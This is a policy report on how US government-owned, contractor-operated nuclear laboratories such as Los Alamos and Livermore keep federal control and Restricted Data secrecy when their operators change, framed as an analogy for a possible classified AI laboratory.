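# Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories: how federal control survives a change of operator, and whether a classified AI laboratory would be the same

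## How the government came to own laboratories that others run

A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory is a research site where the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a contractor employs the staff and runs the site. The contractor, or operator, may be a university, a company or a joint venture. The United States designs its nuclear weapons and submarine reactors in such laboratories. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's (DOE) seventeen national laboratories are GOCO institutions, according to *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, a short history that Sandia National Laboratories, one of the sixteen, publishes about itself.

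Most of the evidence on what happens when the operator changes comes from five laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs and still designs nuclear weapons. Livermore, in California, has been the second weapons design laboratory since 1952. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. Bettis, near Pittsburgh, and Knolls, near Schenectady, New York, develop reactors for the Navy's ships. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and DOE, directs both.

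### From the Army to the Department of Energy

Los Alamos became the model for government-owned laboratories run by contractors. During the Second World War the Army built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Engineer District, which needed an isolated site where physicists could design the weapon. According to *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory's first years, the University of California was chosen as the operator on January 1, 1943, and a nonprofit contract with the District soon followed. *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018) describes Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, urging the university on. The government owned the site, the buildings and the equipment, and the university provided the employees and managers.

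The Atomic Energy Act, approved on August 1, 1946, put the enterprise under the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body of five members. President Truman ordered the transfer, effective at midnight on December 31, in *Executive Order 9816* (Office of the Federal Register, 1946). The order covered all fissionable material, all atomic weapons and their parts, and the plants that processed the material. It also covered "all processes and technical information of any kind" on the subject, along with patents and contracts. The order transferred the interest that the United States or its agencies already held, so it took nothing from the university, which did not own the laboratory.

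The order treated people differently. The civilian employees of the Manhattan District became employees of the Commission, but the physicists and machinists at Los Alamos worked for the University of California, so the order transferred only the university's contract. Most of the workforce was also employed by contractors. In its first report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) counted more than 5,000 direct employees of the District, military and civilian, and more than 50,000 employees of the contractors who ran its installations.

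The Commission's report gives no argument for using contractors rather than making their workers civil servants. It does show that the new agency, about four weeks into the job, wanted above all to avoid any interruption. The Commission told the staff it took over from the Army to go on working as before. More than half of its first appropriation, about $264 million of $501 million, went at once to cover contracts and other obligations that came with the transfer. Putting the contractors' workforce on the federal payroll would have meant absorbing ten times as many people as the District employed directly, in the middle of weapons production. Inertia therefore seems to be a large part of the reason the Commission kept the contractors, though this is an inference from the circumstances. It may not be the only reason, because the Commission also wanted private enterprise to take a broad part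 in its research, and General Electric already stood ready to operate Knolls, which was still under construction.

The reasons people usually give for the model came later. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), a study by a committee of outside experts, mentions access to the management skills of American industry and universities. Sandia National Laboratories adds that contractor staff avoid bureaucratic restrictions and are largely insulated from political pressure, which leaves them free to give honest technical advice. Sandia is itself run by a contractor, so it has a stake in this argument, and contractor staff may be less insulated than it suggests. Staff and managers at all three weapons laboratories complained to the National Research Council committee that the government had once treated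 them as partners but had come to specify their tasks.

Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and split its functions between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which received the laboratories. DOE took over that administration's functions on October 1, 1977. Since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside DOE, has overseen the three weapons laboratories.

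The University of California ran Los Alamos through every one of these reorganizations, and the contract number stayed the same. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) gives it on the title page as W-7405-ENG-36, a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission. DOE's catalog lists the same number for *The University of California and the mobilization of science for national defense*, a paper from the time when the university had operated Los Alamos for almost fifty years. So for the first six decades, the federal agency changed while the contractor stayed the same. Los Alamos offers a test of the reverse case, a change of contractor under the same agency, only after 2006.

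### The contract and the status

An operator works under a special type of federal contract called a management and operating (M&O) contract. *Subpart 17.6* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rules for federal purchasing, defines it as an agreement to operate, maintain or support a government-owned or government-controlled establishment for research, development, special production or testing. The establishment must be "wholly or principally devoted" to major programs of the contracting agency.

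DOE and NNSA now work from a shortened version of these rules, which they adopted with effect from November 3, 2025 in the Department of Energy's *Class Deviation Findings and Determination* (2025). The definition barely moved. A line-by-line comparison by a law firm, Schwabe's *Part 17—Special Contracting Methods* (2025), shows that the facility must now "primarily" serve the agency's programs. The new text did drop four criteria for recognizing an M&O contract, and DOE kept them for itself in the Department of Energy's *Part 917* (2026):

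- The work has to use government-owned or government-controlled facilities, for instance because private enterprise cannot or will not use its own.
- The government has to maintain a "special, close relationship" with the contractor and its personnel in matters such as safety, security and cost.
- The work is wholly or substantially separate from any other business the contractor has.
- The work is long-term and close to the agency's mission, and needs both continuity and special protection for "the orderly transition of personnel and work" if the contractor changes.

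The last criterion matters most for what follows because it makes the possibility of replacing the operator part of the definition of an M&O contract. The Secretary of Energy must personally authorize every use of this type of contract, and must also approve any extension that skips full competition.

Under both versions of the general rules, an M&O contract cannot let the operator make basic government policy, supervise government personnel (except in training) or exercise police and regulatory powers beyond guarding the plant. This limit is weaker than it appears, because the rules treat the agency head's authorization as sufficient proof that the contract respects it.

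According to the rules, the government also often has only a limited ability to bring in competitors or replace an incumbent, because the work is unusual and depends on expertise and continuity. Before awarding a contract, contracting officers must therefore make sure that the agency will be able to intervene in the operator's technical and management decisions whenever it needs to. They must also review each contract at least every five years.

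A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization with a long-term relationship with a sponsoring agency. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, it meets a special long-term need that the agency's own staff and existing contractors could not meet as effectively. The center gets access to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, it must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The government does not intend it to use its privileged position to compete with private firms, but it may do work for others that the private sector does not offer.

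Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are all GOCO sites, and each one's operator holds an M&O contract that specifies the FFRDC arrangement.

When an M&O contract ends, the departing operator leaves behind the laboratory and nearly everything in it, and most of the staff stay too. The National Research Council committee described how personnel at Los Alamos and Livermore abruptly stopped being employees of the University of California and became employees of new companies, with new pension and health benefits. By contrast, a company that builds missiles in its own factory keeps the factory and its engineers if the government gives the next order to a rival, and the rival needs its own. The government may be the company's only customer for the missile, may send inspectors and may classify the design, but the company owns the factory, chooses what else to make there and can offer its engineers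 other work.

The Commission's 1947 inventory lists both arrangements under one contractor. The University of California operated Los Alamos, a 45,000-acre government reservation, and also did atomic research at its own Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, where the government owned only certain buildings and equipment. If the Commission had fallen out with the university that year, it could have replaced the university at Los Alamos, but it would have had little at Berkeley to hand to a new operator.

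### Who has run the laboratories

Los Alamos changed operators in 2006 and on November 1, 2018, according to the University of California's page *Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL)*. Sandia changed operators in 1993 and 2017.

| Laboratory | Operator | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | University of California | 1943 | 2006 |
| | Los Alamos National Security (University of California, Bechtel, Babcock and Wilcox, URS) | 2006 | 2018 |
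| | Triad National Security (University of California, Battelle, Texas A&M) | 2018 | – |
| Livermore | University of California | 1952 | 2007 |
| | Lawrence Livermore National Security (University of California, Bechtel, Babcock and Wilcox, URS, Battelle) | 2007 | – |
| Sandia | Sandia Corporation, under Western Electric (AT&T) | 1949 | 1993 |
| | Sandia Corporation, under Martin Marietta, later Lockheed Martin | 1993 | 2017 |
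| | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (Honeywell) | 2017 | – |
| Bettis | Westinghouse | 1949 | 1999 |
| | Bechtel | 1999 | 2018 |
| | Fluor | 2018 | – |
| Knolls | General Electric | 1946 | 1993 |
| | Martin Marietta, later Lockheed Martin | 1993 | 2009 |
| | Bechtel | 2009 | 2018 |
| | Fluor | 2018 | – |

Some of these changes were less complete than they look in the table. Since the University of California stopped running Los Alamos and Livermore alone, it has been a member of every company that has run either laboratory. In 1993, Sandia Corporation got a new parent but kept its name and its contract work. A skeptic could fairly say that a change of operator doesn't test federal control much if the laboratory keeps its staff, its site and one of its old managers. Sandia in 2017 and the naval laboratories are the cleaner cases, because an unrelated company replaced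 the old one.

### Five kinds of control

Federal control is too coarse to test as a whole, because a government can keep one part of it while giving up another. Five parts are worth considering separately.

Ownership of the site and materials is the plainest form of federal control. The United States owned the Los Alamos reservation and the plutonium on it when the University of California ran the laboratory alone, and it still owns them now.

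*Choice of work and budget* covers what the laboratory does and who pays for it. The government defines the need and funds the work. In fiscal year 2010, DOE gave Los Alamos about $1.68 billion and Livermore about $1.15 billion for work involving science and engineering. Neither operator could have replaced that money with private customers.

*Classification* is the power to decide which facts are secret. In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission reported that the Army had given its highest classification to much of the information on weapons and fissionable material, and that the Commission had kept that classification. Such information belongs to a statutory category called Restricted Data, and federal secrecy rules apply to it no matter who runs the laboratory.

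An operator can offer a physicist a job, but the government decides whether that physicist gets access to secret work. The 1946 Act required the Federal Bureau of Investigation to carry out investigations, and the Commission was arranging them with the bureau before the transfer took effect.

*Operating oversight* is the daily supervision of how the operator runs the laboratory. When the National Research Council committee visited, NNSA had a site office at each weapons laboratory, and the laboratories' scientists spent time collecting approvals to work from home, take a computer off the premises or buy office supplies.

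The government began releasing some of its nuclear materials before the Atomic Energy Commission existed, while keeping the secrecy around weapons as tight as before. In the summer of 1946 the Manhattan District started shipping radioactive isotopes to outside institutions that could handle them safely.

The claim under test is that federal control and classification did not loosen when these laboratories changed operators. One clear case of a new operator gaining power over any of the five kinds of control through the handover itself would count against it. If control loosened for another reason, such as a decision by Congress or DOE to supervise less, the claim would stand but be less reassuring, because the arrangement would protect control against a change of contractor but not against a change in federal policy. The same distinction applies to a classified AI laboratory, where a government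 would have to decide which of the five kinds of control it had to keep.

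## Why secrecy rules do not depend on the operator

*Security Classification of Information*, a study of the American system, traces the secrecy of Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which carried over the Manhattan Project's strict controls. The government also writes security duties into its operating contracts, but Restricted Data is secret because of its subject. A laboratory's weapon designs would therefore remain secret even if its contract ended and nobody took over.

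### Information that is secret by definition

Congress rewrote the Act in 1954. The definition of Restricted Data in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. DOE's current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), use the same definition, with an exception for data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The definition has stayed the same since 1982, although all five laboratories have changed operators, most of them more than once.

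Restricted Data is secret from the start, without an official's decision. If a physicist at Los Alamos works out a new way to make a warhead smaller, her calculation is Restricted Data as soon as she writes it down. Lawyers call such information "born secret." DOE presumes that new information fitting the definition is classified until its Director of Classification makes an initial determination.

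The director may find that the information needs no protection. He or she must consider, among other things, whether experts already know it, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether its release would benefit the public. The director must not classify it if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret. DOE generally presumes that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data, as are features of naval reactors that civilian reactors do not share, and that basic physics and chemistry are unclassified. So information can start out secret without anyone deciding that it should be, but DOE has to justify keeping it secret.

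Only the government can take information out of the category. *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, still gives this power to the Atomic Energy Commission, but DOE now carries out the Commission's classification functions. DOE may release data if publication would not cause "undue risk to the common defense and security." For data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, DOE and the Department of Defense must decide together, and the President settles any disagreement. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. They can move weapon design information back if they agree that it needs the stricter protection.

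An operator has no authority over these rules. It can propose that DOE declassify something, but so can any member of the public.

### From a federal guide to a marked page

DOE decides which facts are secret. Laboratory staff, who are the operator's employees, do much of the daily work of classification by deciding which documents contain those facts.

People who classify documents work from classification guides, which list specific facts and give each one a status. For example, a guide might list a component's purpose as unclassified and its dimensions as Secret Restricted Data. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much damage a disclosure could do. DOE's Office of Classification writes the guides for Restricted Data, sometimes jointly with another agency, and DOE reviews them at least every five years to see whether the information still needs protection.

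The employee who applies a guide is called a Restricted Data derivative classifier. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a contractor's employee to do this job, but only after training and a written designation, and only in subjects that he or she knows well. Classifiers must repeat the training every two years. They must base each decision on a guide, a DOE bulletin or an existing document whose passages are individually marked. A classifier who disagrees with the guide still has to follow it.

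Weapons research sometimes produces facts that no classification guide covers. The classifier must then send the document containing them through the responsible agency official to the Director of Classification, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance applies. If it does not, the director must report a decision within 90 days of receiving the document. In the meantime, the laboratory must protect the document as Secret Restricted Data or higher.

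Secrecy is also easier to add than to remove. A derivative classifier can raise a document's classification based on another marked document, but can lower it only with a classification guide. Anyone who wants to publish a paper that might contain Restricted Data must first send it to DOE or to an official DOE has authorized. Restricted Data stays classified even if it leaks to the press, and cleared staff may not confirm that the published version is accurate.

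DOE can make one narrow exception to federal control over declassification by giving contractor staff the authority to declassify documents. The older rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already allowed this, and required contractors without that authority to send their documents to the government. A contractor employee with this authority can determine that a document contains nothing that DOE's guides make secret, but cannot decide that a secret fact is no longer secret.

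The rules encourage and expect staff with access to challenge classifications they think are wrong, and forbid retaliation against those who do. The agency has to answer within 60 days. A scientist who is unhappy with the answer, or who has waited 180 days without one, can appeal to the Director of Classification and then to a more senior DOE official. The operator cannot at any stage settle a dispute about what counts as Restricted Data.

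An operator has no say over what is secret, but it can affect how well a laboratory keeps its secrets. A bad operator's classifiers might be careless, or might mark everything Secret to stay out of trouble, and a classification guide cannot prevent either. For this reason, the rules require agencies to check a sample of classification decisions.

### One report and two operators

Suppose a physicist at Los Alamos finishes a report in October 2018 on how the plutonium core of a warhead changes with age. A colleague checks it against a DOE guide and marks it Secret Restricted Data. Both work for Los Alamos National Security. On November 1 their employer becomes Triad, but they keep the same desks and the report stays in the same safe.

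The report is still about the design of a nuclear weapon, so it is still Restricted Data, and its marking does not need to change. Under the current rules, the first page carries the classification level, a warning that the document contains Restricted Data, and a short block with the classifier's name and position, the agency and office if they are not obvious, and the title and date of the classification guide. The block does not have to include the name of the company that runs the laboratory. There is no expiry date to reset, because Restricted Data is never declassified automatically.

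DOE rewrote these rules on December 21, 2018, seven weeks after Triad took over, but the timing seems to be a coincidence. DOE's notice of the rewrite, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), has a docket number from 2016, and DOE explained that laws and policies had changed since it issued the previous rules in 1997. Under both versions, only people whom DOE has authorized can declassify Restricted Data documents.

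Triad also took over DOE's more detailed instructions to its contractors. Modification 231 to Triad's contract lists the orders that bind the company (Department of Energy, 2026). The order on identifying classified information dates from October 2014, four years before the handover, and has been part of Triad's contract since the award. DOE has replaced other orders since Triad took charge. A 2023 version of the information security order entered the contract in July 2024, and a 2024 version of the personnel security order followed in March 2025. The security rules at Los Alamos have therefore changed more during Triad's tenure than they did at the handover.

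The people who could read the report on October 31 can still read it the next day, because DOE cleared them based on their backgrounds rather than their employer. Triad's incoming managers need their own clearances before they can read it. The outgoing managers no longer have a reason to see it but must still keep its contents secret. Triad has some influence over access because it assigns the work. If it moves the physicist to an unclassified project, she may lose access to her own report.

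### Clearing people and companies

A person needs both a clearance and a need to know to read Restricted Data. Section 145 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a contractor to agree in writing to deny anyone access to the data until federal investigators have reported on that person's character, associations and loyalty. DOE then decides whether giving the person access would endanger the country. Its highest clearance, Q, covers Restricted Data up to Top Secret, while the lower L clearance covers it only at the Confidential level.

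Under the need-to-know rule, a clearance gives access only to the classified information that the holder's work requires. A chemist at Los Alamos with a Q clearance has no right to read about warhead electronics if her work does not involve them. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which sets the security rules for companies that handle classified information, also requires cleared staff to report parts of their private lives, including foreign travel and contacts with foreigners. Even a private trip abroad normally needs advance approval.

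The U.S. Code also lets DOE authorize its contractors' employees to share Restricted Data with members of the armed forces and with Department of Defense staff and contractors. The department must certify that these readers need the data for their duties, and its security procedures must match DOE's reasonably well. An Air Force officer could therefore read the physicist's report even if DOE had not investigated him, but Triad could not give him access on its own authority.

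Companies need a clearance too, so a change of operator does require a new decision. According to the Department of Defense, a company cannot see classified information until it has a facility clearance, which makes it eligible for access up to a certain level. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that the government needs it to have access. Most companies that work for the Department of Defense sign a separate security agreement, but DOE binds its contractors through the operating contract.

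The company must also declare its foreign ties. The government checks whether a foreign owner, lender or other party could direct the company's decisions in a way that exposed secrets or damaged the classified work. The ability to influence who sits on the board can be enough, even if the foreign party never uses it. A company under such influence is ineligible for access until it has put in place safeguards that satisfy the government. A foreign-owned engineering firm that wanted to run Los Alamos would have to change its structure to meet the secrecy rules before it could see a weapon design.

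The penalties apply to both individuals and companies. Section 224 of the Act allows up to life in prison for anyone who passes on Restricted Data with the intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. If the person only had reason to believe the disclosure would do either, the maximum is ten years. DOE's rules also make it an offense to misclassify information knowingly, willfully or through negligence, with sanctions ranging from a reprimand or dismissal to civil and criminal penalties.

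The threat to operators is mostly financial. Section 234B of the Act lets DOE fine a contractor when the company or its employees break the security rules, and Congress originally set the limit at $100,000 per violation. Congress also told DOE to write contracts that reduce the contractor's fee after a violation. These sums are small next to a laboratory budget of well over a billion dollars a year, so the risk of losing the contract probably worries an operator more than the fine. A new operator faces the same penalties as the old one.

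### Secrets under the executive order

Most other government secrets are classified under an order from the President. These secrets, called national security information, include spy reports, military plans and diplomatic cables. The current order is Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, which the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives published in August 2026, still cites it as the source of the rules.

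| | Restricted Data | National security information |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act, which only Congress can amend | Executive Order 13526, which a president can replace |
| What makes it secret | Its subject | An official's decision |
| Private work | DOE can classify it | Outside the order unless the government owns or controls it, or it was produced for the government |
| Automatic declassification | Never | Possible on a set date or event |
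| Final appeal when the public requests a declassification review | DOE, or the Department of Defense for some military information | A panel of officials from several agencies |

The two systems also differ in how far they protect secrets from the government's own leaders. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in July that President Trump said Pulte, his acting director of national intelligence, could declassify "whatever" he wants. Former officials feared that this would expose intelligence secrets. A president can delegate broad power over secrets that depend on an executive order, but Congress has given the power to release weapon designs to particular departments. The intelligence director shares that power only for information about other countries' nuclear programs, and must exercise it jointly with DOE.

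Congress does not seem to have assumed that the President could release Restricted Data at will. In 1992 it passed a provision that let him publish data on the American stockpile if the former Soviet states agreed to do the same. This permission would have had little point if he already had the power. Congress repealed the provision in 1994. A president could still argue that the Constitution gives him the authority as commander in chief, or he could replace a Secretary of Energy who refused to cooperate. The statutory restrictions on Restricted Data therefore constrain an operator much more than a determined president.

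The two systems treat private work differently, but this hardly matters at Los Alamos. The operator writes its reports for the government, so the executive order could cover them even without the Atomic Energy Act. The difference matters when a company develops something with its own money in its own building, as most AI companies do.

### When the government classifies private work

The best-known test case is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a way of enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems began developing it in 1992, and in 1996 the American uranium enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. In June 2001 the Department of Energy (2001) announced that the Secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process as Restricted Data, even though the information was privately generated.

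The government classified SILEX because a method for making reactor fuel could also make the material for a bomb. SILEX was reputed to be cheaper than existing methods, which made it more attractive for both purposes. The newsletter Secrecy News (2001) quoted a DOE official who called the classification process "non-adversarial" and said that the owners would not contest it.

*A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* (Aftergood, 2007) described the SILEX case as extremely rare in American classification policy, since the government ordinarily has to own or control information before it can classify it. The Federation of American Scientists later corrected its own account after hearing from DOE officials about other cases. The head of DOE's classification office recalled at least one, which involved a similar laser technology. His predecessor remembered that in the early 1970s the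 government had also treated some work by KMS Fusion, a private company, as classified.

SILEX remained secret as it moved toward commercial use. According to FAS, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted General Electric-Hitachi a license to build a SILEX plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, despite objections from arms control groups that the technology could help weapons spread. Global Laser Enrichment, a company in Wilmington, had to ask DOE and the Commission to approve its plan for disposing of classified equipment. Its letter, *Request for Approval of Disposal Method of Classified Matter*, carries the Restricted Data warning. The same secrecy law can therefore cover a Los Alamos report and a private company's scrap metal, whether or not the government owns the facility.

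The legal objection to this power is that the government can restrict property it neither made nor paid for. An inventor could spend years on an enrichment method and then learn that he may not describe it to investors, sell it abroad or hire a foreign engineer to improve it. He might argue that the government had in effect taken his invention and owed him compensation. SILEX did not test such a claim, because the owners accepted the decision. They may have had reason to welcome it, since secrecy also keeps a process from competitors.

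The free-speech objection is broader because it also applies to people with no commercial interest. Someone who has never held a clearance could work out a classified fact from published physics and commit a crime by explaining it to others. American courts are deeply suspicious of government orders that forbid publication in advance, and a law that makes ideas secret as soon as someone thinks of them comes close to a standing order of that kind.

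Public-interest groups objected to the whole idea of privately generated Restricted Data. DOE responded, Secrecy News reported, with a 1998 regulation that allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify such information. The current Code of Federal Regulations keeps that limit. The decision must be in writing, the two officials cannot delegate it, and DOE must announce it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but need not reveal any details. DOE's general limits on classification also forbid secrecy meant to restrain competition or hide embarrassing facts.

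These safeguards make casual use of the power less likely, but they do not resolve critics' objection that the government should not have it at all. They also leave private inventors uncertain. The presumption that new nuclear information is secret has no clear exception for private work, so an inventor cannot easily tell whether he may discuss his work before the Secretary decides.

In 1979 the courts came close to deciding whether the Constitution's protection of free speech allows the government to keep a private citizen's own ideas secret. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could lead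 to nuclear war, which would make the freedom to publish worthless. The magazine appealed, but a newspaper printed similar information that September, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled.

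## The changes of operator at Los Alamos and Livermore

The law on Restricted Data did not stop Wen Ho Lee, a computer scientist at Los Alamos, from copying secret computer codes that simulate nuclear weapons. On March 6, 1999, the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen American bomb secrets through a computer scientist at the laboratory, and within days the press identified him as Lee. Hugh Gusterson's *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2011) tells the story from the laboratory's side. Gusterson, an anthropologist who has studied weapons scientists since 1987, sympathizes with them. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling national security information, and the government held him in solitary confinement for 278 days before it dropped all but one count. Gusterson thinks Lee deserved to lose his job and his clearance. But no evidence showed that Lee had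 given the codes to another country, and the judge apologized to him from the bench.

In the summer of 2000, before that case ended, an audit found two disks of weapons design data missing from their vault. They turned up a few days later behind a copying machine. By then senators and newspapers were describing the scientists of Los Alamos as careless and arrogant. Gusterson blames the storage system instead. Los Alamos kept its disks in one central vault, although its scientists worked on several mesas. Livermore had by then moved much of its classified data onto a secure network.

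The security rules tightened quickly. FBI agents gave weapons scientists polygraph tests, and the laboratory removed the floppy disk drives that had let Lee make his copies. Gusterson found one senior warhead designer going through his filing cabinets to stamp "secret" on the second-to-last page of each report, in case the last page fell off.

The government also created NNSA in 2000 to manage the weapons complex better, according to Benedict's *The US nuclear weapons complex needs a new role* (2014). NNSA's headquarters sets priorities and provides the money, while its site offices oversee the contracts. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, later described NNSA as an extra level of bureaucracy. The University of California was still the only operator at both laboratories, so this tightening came from federal policy, not a new contractor.

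### The Energy Secretary opens the contract to bids

The university lost its position as sole operator of Los Alamos because of how it managed the laboratory's business affairs. The Daily Bruin (2003), a student newspaper at the university's Los Angeles campus, reported that two of the laboratory's investigators, Glenn Walp and Steve Doran, claimed the laboratory had fired them after they told superiors about missing equipment and fraudulent charge-card purchases. Physics Today's *LANL Contract to Open for Bid* (2003) described their allegations as the latest in a series of problems going back to the Lee case.

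Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced in the Department of Energy's *DOE To Compete Los Alamos National Laboratory Management and Operations Contract* (2003) that he would open the contract to full competition when it expired in September 2005, and that the university could bid. He held the university responsible for "systemic management failures" but praised its science. He let it finish the contract because, he wrote, ending it early would have disrupted the laboratory's work and hurt morale, and the university was already correcting the problems.

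Abraham's memo, written more than two years before the contract was awarded, also limited how much a new operator could change. He treated the staff as a national asset that the next operator would take over. He ordered that any competition provide for keeping the existing workforce and preserving the laboratory's "culture of scientific skepticism and peer review." If the university lost, the government would have to protect current employees' pensions.

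DOE had not put the Los Alamos contract up for bid in 60 years, and the university had vowed never to compete for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Woes Give New Ammo to Critics of UC* (2003). In 2004, Congress went further than Abraham and required competition for both Los Alamos and Livermore. DOE kept the university at Livermore for at least two more years so that it could hold the two competitions separately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Will Split Bidding to Operate 2 Nuclear Labs* (2004).

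### Two new companies with the same old partner

NNSA raised the management fee sharply to attract industrial bidders. *It's a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore*, by Lucibella and Levine in the American Physical Society's newspaper, reports that only private companies could bid. The University of California therefore formed a company, Los Alamos National Security (LANS), with the engineering firm Bechtel and two other industrial partners. LANS won the contract in December 2005 over a team of Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas. One critic told the Los Angeles Times, in *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*, that it was hard to see how the university could have earned a vote of confidence.

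The university no longer ran the laboratory alone, but it still had a role there. Bechtel would handle daily management and the university would run the science, according to Physics Today's *LANL has new boss* (2006). Each appointed three members of the company's board. The Daily Bruin (2006) reported that 16 of the 20 new leaders came from outside Los Alamos. But the new director, Michael Anastasio, had been running Livermore, the university's other weapons laboratory.

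LANS took over on June 1, 2006, after a transition of about six months, during which NNSA's *Integrated Execution Plan for Contract Transition* required work to continue without interruption. According to an NNSA notice, LANS had to hire all current employees except certain senior managers and offer them pay and benefits "substantially equivalent" to what the university provided. The University of California kept the pension obligations for people who had retired or left, while LANS's plans took on those for active employees who accepted its offers.

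Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006) cited a newspaper report that about 95 percent of employees had responded to those offers by mid-May. Some of those responses may have been refusals, so the figure is not a transfer rate. Later evidence suggests that few people left. A senior scientist at Los Alamos told the National Research Council committee that about 4 percent of the staff had been leaving each year.

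The handover at Livermore changed the senior leadership even less. In May 2007 DOE chose Lawrence Livermore National Security (LLNS), a company with the same partners as LANS plus Battelle, a nonprofit research organization. DOE's *DOE Selects Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC to Manage its Lawrence Livermore* (2007) described LLNS as the first new contractor since the laboratory opened. Yet George Miller, who had become director in 2006 under the university, stayed until 2011.

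LLNS took over Livermore on October 1, 2007. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2007), a federal safety watchdog, noted that the laboratory had moved its date for finishing new safety controls at its plutonium facility from mid-November to September 30, the day before the handover. The board's representative considered the new controls a significant improvement. In this case, the change of operator sped up compliance with a federal requirement.

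The duty to hire everyone on the first day did not protect Livermore employees from a budget shortfall in the following months, and many lost their jobs. Between 2006 and 2008 the laboratory laid off about 440 people, including about 150 scientists and engineers, and almost 1,500 more accepted buyouts, according to Lucibella and Levine. The workforce fell from about 9,000 to 7,000. In *LLNL receives approval on Workforce Restructuring Plan* (2008), the laboratory blamed both a decline in federal funding and the cost of changing contractors. Miller put more weight on the change of contractor, telling a Senate subcommittee that the latest job cuts were largely related to it, as Lobsenz reported in *Defense Daily*.

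### What the National Research Council committee found

By this time many employees at both laboratories were blaming the new contracts for low morale. Congress ordered a study of all three weapons laboratories in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2010. The study committee delivered its first report, on management, in February 2012, according to the Department of Energy (2014), and the National Academies Press published it in 2013. A second report, on the quality of the science, followed that September.

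The committee visited each laboratory and held panels with staff at every level, from bench scientists to senior managers. At Los Alamos and Livermore it also held public sessions where anyone could speak and managers agreed to stay away. It met officials from NNSA, DOE and Congress, reviewed earlier studies and read the contracts. These methods were better suited to finding out what people disliked than to measuring what the handovers had changed, because the committee visited in 2011 and depended heavily on people's memories of earlier years.

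The committee found that the relationship between NNSA and the laboratories was "becoming dysfunctional," and elsewhere called it broken. A Los Alamos physicist wrote that he needed five signatures to attend a meeting of the American Physical Society. A Livermore employee with more than 30 years' experience said that efficiency had dropped by at least half over twenty years, and that the decline had sped up after the contract changed. In one recent dispute, NNSA headquarters tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgment about how to carry out a task, and Congress objected to the order in a committee report.

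The committee attributed many of these problems to a loss of trust. Failures in safety, security and business practices at Los Alamos had led NNSA to watch all three laboratories more closely. The site offices at Los Alamos and Livermore each had more than 100 positions, and the committee found that NNSA had staffed them largely to check compliance with regulations. Only about a tenth of the Los Alamos site office worked on the mission. The committee also warned that scientists were doing fewer experiments because of the approvals they needed first.

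The National Research Council committee did not blame the new contracts for most of these problems. It found very little in them about how to manage science and engineering, and neither staff nor managers could say where the most burdensome procedures came from. The most significant problems also appeared at Sandia, which had kept the same contractor since 1993.

The comparison with Sandia suggests that the handovers of 2006 and 2007 were probably not the main cause. It doesn't rule out for-profit management in general, because Sandia's operator also belonged to a for-profit company, Lockheed Martin. The committee also thought that mistrust had spread from Los Alamos to the other laboratories, so if the new contract had made matters worse at Los Alamos, some of the effect could have reached Sandia.

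### The fee and the other new costs

The new contracts made both laboratories more expensive to run. As sole operator, the University of California never received more than $7.65 million a year in fees for Los Alamos or $6.75 million for Livermore, according to Lucibella and Levine. Fees under the new companies rose to about $60 million and $40 million. The new operator of Los Alamos also had to pay New Mexico's tax on business receipts, which the university had not owed as a public institution. Both laboratories had to contribute about $30 million a year toward pensions, and health care costs at Livermore rose by about $10 million.

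The table compares these costs with the money each laboratory received from DOE in fiscal year 2010 for work involving science and engineering. The dollar amounts come from the National Research Council committee, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee under the university | Under $10 million | Under $10 million |
| Annual fee under the new company | About $60 million | About $40 million |
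| DOE funding for science and engineering | $1,681 million | $1,153 million |
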